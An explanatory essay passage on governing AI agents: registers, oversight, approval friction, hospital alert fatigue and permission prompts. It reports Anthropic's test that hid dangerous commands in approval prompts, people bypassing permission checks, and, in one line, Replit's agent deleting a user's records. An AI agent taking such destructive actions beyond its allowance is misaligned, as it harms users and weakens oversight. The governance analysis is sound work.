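One argument for the exclusion is that the old guidance burdened banks. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. According to a blog post on risktemplate-site.pages.dev (2026), a site that sells compliance templates, banks couldn't get a clear answer on whether adding a language model to a product created a "model" under the old guidance, and their staff were applying yearly reviews to systems that changed constantly. The post quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, saying the guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty".

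The other argument is that AI changes too fast for any fixed framework to keep up, which American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests is why supervisors left it out. The piece also contrasts the old guidance, which addressed the risk of using bad models, with the new guidance, which recognises the risk of not using models at all. If a bank avoids a good fraud detector because it can't complete the paperwork, its customers are less protected from fraud.

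Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objects that supervisors removed it without replacing it. Banks already have AI committees and policies against unapproved tools, but the piece argues that such a policy is only an instruction until the bank has evidence that staff follow it. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

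Another objection in the piece is that the old approach covered one model at a time, while agents pass work to one another, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. This is a reason to want new guidance, but it also supports the agencies' view that the old guidance didn't fit.

The argument about speed is convincing for technical tests but much weaker for records. A bank may learn little about an agent that writes emails from a method for validating a credit-scoring formula, and any test designed in 2026 may be out of date a year later. But a record of an agent's owner, its purpose and the systems it can change is just as useful whichever language model the agent runs on. The agencies could have left open how to validate agents and still asked banks to list them.

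### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, introduced a framework for OCC examiners to evaluate how banks use AI in normal business. The OCC published the full text with news release 2026-97a.

The framework also covers ordinary agents, such as one that sorts email, although its name suggests machines cleverer than people. An executive order that autumn had adopted "super intelligence" as the US government's term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

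The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and places no new requirements on banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks can still learn from it what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks can't be criticised merely for departing from the framework, but they will probably prepare answers to questions they know in advance.

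The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC rates risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether anyone can reverse the agent's decisions, how sensitive its data is, how broad its permissions are and what other systems depend on it. By these factors, the shop's refund agent would rank fairly high if a bank ran it, because it pays refunds below $200 without approval and mistaken payments may be hard to recover. An agent that only drafted replies about refunds would rank much lower, even with the same language model.

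**Human oversight.** The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the agent act by itself and can step in. The choice depends partly on volume. If the refund agent handles 300 emails a day and each approval takes two minutes, approvals would take ten hours a day. A person on the loop would have time to review only unusual cases, and needs both the authority and a practical way to stop the agent.

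**Documentation.** Before an agent goes live, and again after any material change, a bank may record:

- what the agent is for, and what it is not for
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it can reach, and what actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

The bank's inventory may then link these limits to an owner, a monitoring plan and a plan for continuing the work if the agent fails. A commissioned system's specification and maintenance contract used to record much the same facts. The framework supplies most of what the April guidance lacked on records, but only as a suggestion, so a bank could leave its agents unlisted without breaching either document.

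### State and British supervisors

About 79% of American banks answer to a state agency as well as a federal one, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published a guide with questions for examiners to ask about AI, documents to request and risk tiers. Most state-supervised banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the guide covers many banks that the federal guidance on models largely leaves out. Like the OCC's framework, the guide gives examiners material they may use.

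Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some tools for checking that banks' AI operates safely, even without federal rules. The claim is plausible for records, since examiners have long asked banks to show who is responsible for what.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, chose a broader scope. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 defines models to include methods with qualitative outputs, such as text, and has no exclusion for AI. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator asks these banks to keep a full inventory of their models, rate each one by importance and complexity, have independent staff validate it, and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system.

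Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based tools that are not models but strongly influence business decisions. This comes closer to covering home-made workflows than the American guidance does, though simple workflows would still fall outside it. The drawback is that staff have to decide whether each borderline tool belongs on the list. It is too early to say whether banks under SS1/23 have fewer failures than American ones.

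### What an agent register records

An agent register lists each of an organisation's agents with its owner, purpose, permissions and risk level. The table shows what an entry for the invented refund agent might contain and why someone might need it.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Why someone might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Pays refunds for returned items; leaves payment disputes to staff | To tell a fault from a deliberate choice |
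| Owner and deputy | Head of customer service; a team leader | To ask a question or have the agent switched off |
| Account and connections | Its own account; email, orders and payments | To find the agent after a breach at a supplier |
| Trigger | Any email to the returns address | To know when it acts |
| Who relies on it | Customers; finance, for the monthly accounts | To warn people about wrong results |
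| Version | Instructions of 3 June; name of the language model | To connect a new fault to a recent change |
| Risk level | High, because it pays out money | To decide how closely to check it |
| Last review | Finance, 10 June; test for payment disputes due by 1 July | To see what remains unfinished |

The version field has to record more than a spreadsheet's would, because an agent can change without its builder doing anything. A supplier may replace the language model, or a colleague may edit a document that the agent uses. If the shop starts paying wrong refunds, staff first need to find out what changed shortly before the errors began.

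The platform can fill in the account, connections, trigger and model automatically, which saves the builder time and prevents some mistakes. It can't fill in the agent's purpose or who depends on its results, so someone has to enter these by hand.

Each agent's owner should be a person rather than a committee, so that there is someone to contact. American Banker suggests that banks check whether they could name the person responsible for each agent in a critical process if a supervisor asked, without having to call around first. A bank that listed one manager as the owner of 200 agents would pass this test, but the manager would probably know little about most of them.

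### Finding agents that nobody registered

A register that depends on builders to report their own agents will be incomplete. Some builders won't know the register exists, and others won't report their agents because they expect the form to lead to more work. An organisation can search for the missing agents in several ways.

The easiest place to look for unregistered agents is the platform used to build them. ChatGPT and Copilot Studio store the agents that people create there, so an administrator can compare a platform's records with the register. This check misses agents on platforms that the company doesn't run.

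The company's other systems also hold traces of agents. When a builder connects an agent to a calendar or customer database, that system usually records which outside application received permission. An administrator can check these records for unfamiliar names. Network logs may show traffic to AI services, software on company laptops can look for installed agents, and expense claims may include AI subscriptions. None of these reliably reveals what an agent does. A hundred visits to an AI service could come from one agent or from an employee asking questions.

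Agents outside the company's systems are the hardest to find. American Banker mentions browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. If an employee pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account at home, the company may have no record of it.

A search can also give a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from the register. Suppose the register lists 300 agents, and a separate search finds 200, of which 120 are on the register. The search has found 40% of the registered agents. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, the 80 it found are 40% of all unregistered agents, so there are about 200 unregistered agents and 500 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

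The estimate will usually be too low, because both the register and the search are likely to miss agents on personal accounts. The organisation can still track it over time. If the search keeps finding the same proportion of unregistered agents, asking people to register isn't working.

If a company finds an unregistered agent and punishes its builder, or immediately switches off a useful one, others have a reason to hide theirs by moving to personal accounts. A short period in which anyone can register an agent without penalty would probably reveal more agents, though the company may have to shut down dangerous ones immediately.

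### Why a list is not a review

A register entry can be complete and accurate even when the agent is faulty, so someone still has to test the agent. For example, the refund agent's entry could name the right owner, connections and language model while the agent refunds customers the list price instead of the price they paid.

The Federal Reserve text says "effective challenge" requires reviewers with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A register can record whether such people have reviewed an agent, but filling in the "last review" field takes no expertise. American Banker makes a similar point by noting that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors.

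The register can even increase risk if colleagues take an entry as a sign of approval. A sales manager who finds an agent in the company's register may trust it with customer data, although the entry shows only that somebody filled in a form. Marking each entry as "registered" or "reviewed" would reduce this risk.

Lists also go out of date. Owners change jobs, builders add connections, and the whole company comes to rely on a tool built for one team. An auditor could estimate how outdated the list is by picking ten entries at random each month and asking each named owner to explain what the agent does, show its latest test results and demonstrate how to stop it. An owner who can't stop the agent is a more urgent problem than an entry with a missing field.

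An unfinished item in the register needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. JPMorgan's reviewers had told the CIO to automate its error-prone spreadsheets, but nobody checked whether it had, and the bank went on using the model. If the refund agent's test for payment disputes isn't ready by 1 July, the platform could withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds until the owner supplies the test.

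## Delay and approval: putting friction back on purpose

When a system took six months to build, people had six months to object to it. The manager who asked for it might change their mind, or a colleague might notice a fault. When an agent is built and deployed in one afternoon, the first person to object may be a customer.

For most of those six months the request was waiting in a queue, which protected nobody. Delay helps only if someone can learn something during it and still stop the project. A much shorter pause can therefore protect people just as well if someone uses it to examine the project.

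### Substitutes for a slow build

The online shop, whose refund agent handles 300 emails a day, could add a deliberate delay by holding each refund for 24 hours. Every morning, it would send finance a list of pending refunds so that finance could cancel any wrong ones before the money left. Without the list, the hold would delay customers' refunds without helping finance catch mistakes.

In a staged release, the agent starts with a small share of the work. Suppose it gets 2% of refunds wrong. If it handles every email, it makes about 42 mistakes in its first week. If it handles 15 emails a day and staff deal with the rest, it makes about two. The 105 emails in this week-long trial have an 88% chance (1 - 0.98^105) of including at least one mistake. A fault that affects one email in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of occurring, so it would probably not appear in the trial. Someone also has to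 check all 105 replies to find any mistakes.

In a parallel run, the agent would draft refunds while staff kept deciding them, and someone would explain each difference. This would probably expose the unclear 30-day rule, because the agent and the staff would disagree about some returns. Running both also doubles the work for a while, so managers may be tempted to skip the parallel run, as JPMorgan did.

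A cap limits how fast losses grow. With its limit of $2,000 a day, the refund agent could lose at most $6,000 over an unwatched three-day weekend.

A confirmation prompt makes the agent wait until a person approves an action. A second signature requires approval from someone other than the builder. Both take a person's time at every action, so the shop might keep the second signature for actions it can't undo, such as deleting customer records. Prompts are easy to add, and hospitals have used them for decades, with mixed results.

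### Medication alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software can check the dose, the patient's allergies and their other drugs, and show a warning if something looks wrong. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, about 2,300 a day, and overrode 98% of them.

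Overriding an alert is often the right decision, for instance when the patient has already taken the drug safely. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate may therefore reflect poor alerts rather than careless doctors. But Poly and colleagues also list five studies that looked for harm to patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

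Needless alerts also make useful ones less effective, an effect called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to read. Another explanation is habit. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts automatically and miss the real ones.

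Suppose one approval prompt in 100 concerns a real danger, and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. A person would have to read for 50 minutes, on average, to find one danger. Approving everything unread would be right 99 times out of 100, so a busy person soon learns to approve without reading.

Alerts can still improve prescribing, because an alert that doctors usually ignore may change a few decisions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies. Most of these studies were weakly designed, and a smaller share of the randomised trials showed a benefit (eight of 13).

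How much a doctor must do in response to an alert seems to matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai hospital whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |
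| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign these levels at random. It may have kept the strictest one for the clearest errors, which doctors would have corrected more readily anyway. But that probably does not fully explain the difference between 1% and 54%.

The same hospital had pharmacists review some flagged prescriptions, but this rarely worked as a second signature. If a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, the software could send it to a pharmacist, but only when one was online. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists received only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, about 1%, and ran out of time on 295 of those. Doctors could also overrule a pharmacist's refusal by writing down a reason. If an action can't be undone,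 the system should block it when the second person doesn't respond.

Blocking an action completely has its own dangers. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early because some patients got the antibiotic late and others stopped warfarin by mistake.

Rare, specific alerts may stay effective for longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs, fewer alerts than the Hamilton hospital produced in two days. Doctors accepted 1,479 of them (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

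### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour the experiment measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, an automated check that decides which actions may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

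Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, but showing fewer prompts would not have been enough, because even fresh testers missed about 83%. The testers also had less to lose than usual, since they were not working on their own code.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The 89% also doesn't show how many safe commands the check would block. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People who choose different modes may do different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes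 to live systems themselves.

Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read some requests. Plans come less often than command prompts, and they are easier to change before the work starts. The shop could ask a manager to approve the refund agent's rules once, instead of approving 300 refunds a day.

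Web browsers offer similar evidence. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about untrustworthy security certificates, but only 33% of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered users' decisions about sites, so they saw fewer repeated warnings.

### New rules at a computer science conference

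The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to replace a barrier of effort it recently lost. Proving a theorem and writing it up used to require a good understanding of the problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without that understanding. The committee worried that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

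STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the increase doesn't prove the rules failed. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

| New rule | What it replaces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
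| At most five papers per author | The time that each paper used to take | 333 people writing alone could still submit 1,665 papers |
| Named authors and public submissions | The reluctance to spend months on a weak paper | Newcomers have little reputation to lose |
| A video in which an author explains the paper | The understanding that came from doing the work | Fluent speakers may have an advantage |

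The video is the most interesting of these because the effort it takes depends on what the author knows. STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes. *The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk for the 2026 conference, but the new rule doesn't require polish. An author who understands the paper could probably record an explanation in an afternoon, while one who generated it with a few prompts would first have to learn what it says. This is the kind of useful inefficiency that Ohm and Frankle describe.

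STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and forbid AI-generated presentations. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the total number of papers may have fallen after the 16 November deadline. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which seems inconsistent with STOC's statement that the written paper is the main object of review.

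The theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), welcomes the "friction" that the video adds but worries about authors who aren't native English speakers. He also notes that the limit of five may hurt students whose adviser writes many papers.

Nobody yet knows whether the rules work. STOC calls them experiments and will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell which rule helped, because the committee introduced them all at once and also allowed reviewers to use AI. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a similar proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

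A company could borrow the idea behind the video. Before a high-risk agent goes live, its builder could spend ten minutes explaining to someone outside the team what the agent does and when it should refuse to act. That would replace part of the conversation a manager once had with a programmer.

### When people go round the checks

The main objection to adding friction is that it drives staff to shadow IT, meaning software they use or build without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An agent run from a personal account has no reviewer and no entry in the register, so a strict rule could leave the organisation less safe than a mild one.

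Unapproved use of AI seems to be common. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. The survey relies on people's own accounts, and it doesn't show that obstacles were the reason. Some employees may have had no approved tool or may not have known the policy.

Records from Claude Code show more directly how people respond to repeated checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. This shows that many people remove a check when they can, although it is not shadow IT, because the product offered these options. Anthropic also reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing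 its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

The usual reply is that the approved route must be easier than the unapproved one. A company can achieve this for low-risk agents by offering a platform with the common connectors already set up, realistic test data and someone to ask for help, and by letting these agents go live at once. An employee who can build and launch an agent this way in ten minutes has little reason to use a personal account.

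The reply is weaker for a dangerous agent, because a route with a proper review will always be slower than one without, so the company has to make the unapproved route fail. If the shop's payment system accepts refunds only from registered agents, an employee can still build an unregistered one, but it can't issue refunds. Any approval process that people would rather avoid therefore needs limits on access to back it up.

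### Where to put friction

A check takes about as much time and effort for a harmless action as for a disastrous one, so an organisation should choose which actions to check based on how hard they are to undo and how many people they affect.

| | Affects only the builder | Affects customers or other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | No check | Staged release and a record of every action |
| Hard to undo | A backup and one clear prompt | Waiting period, cap and second signature |

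Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each comment himself.

Friction also belongs at deployment rather than during experiments. A long approval process would have kept the accountants at Lincoln National Life from trying the two-week version of their payment system. Builders should be free to try things with invented data. The checks should start when an agent is given live data, a trigger or other users, and should be repeated whenever it is given more. An experiment on a live database, like the one in which Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's records, counts as deployment.

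An organisation also has to measure whether a check catches anything, which hospitals have often failed to do. For *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, researchers asked hospital staff how effective their alerts were. Seventeen people gave an opinion, and none offered evidence. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a more basic obstacle. When an alert led a clinician to correct an order, the hospital's records did not keep the original, so the researchers couldn't document the mistakes the alerts had caught. A company should therefore record what each agent tried to do, as well as what it did after the check.

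A record of 1,000 approvals in a row could mean that every request was safe or that the manager has stopped reading them. The company can find out by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that has no effect if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment. Out of 20 such requests, a manager as inattentive as the testers would catch about three, while one with an 80% catch rate would catch 16. If the manager catches few of them, the company should automate the check or replace it with a rarer and clearer one. If the manager catches nearly all of them but has found no real problem in a year, the company can probably ask for approval less often.
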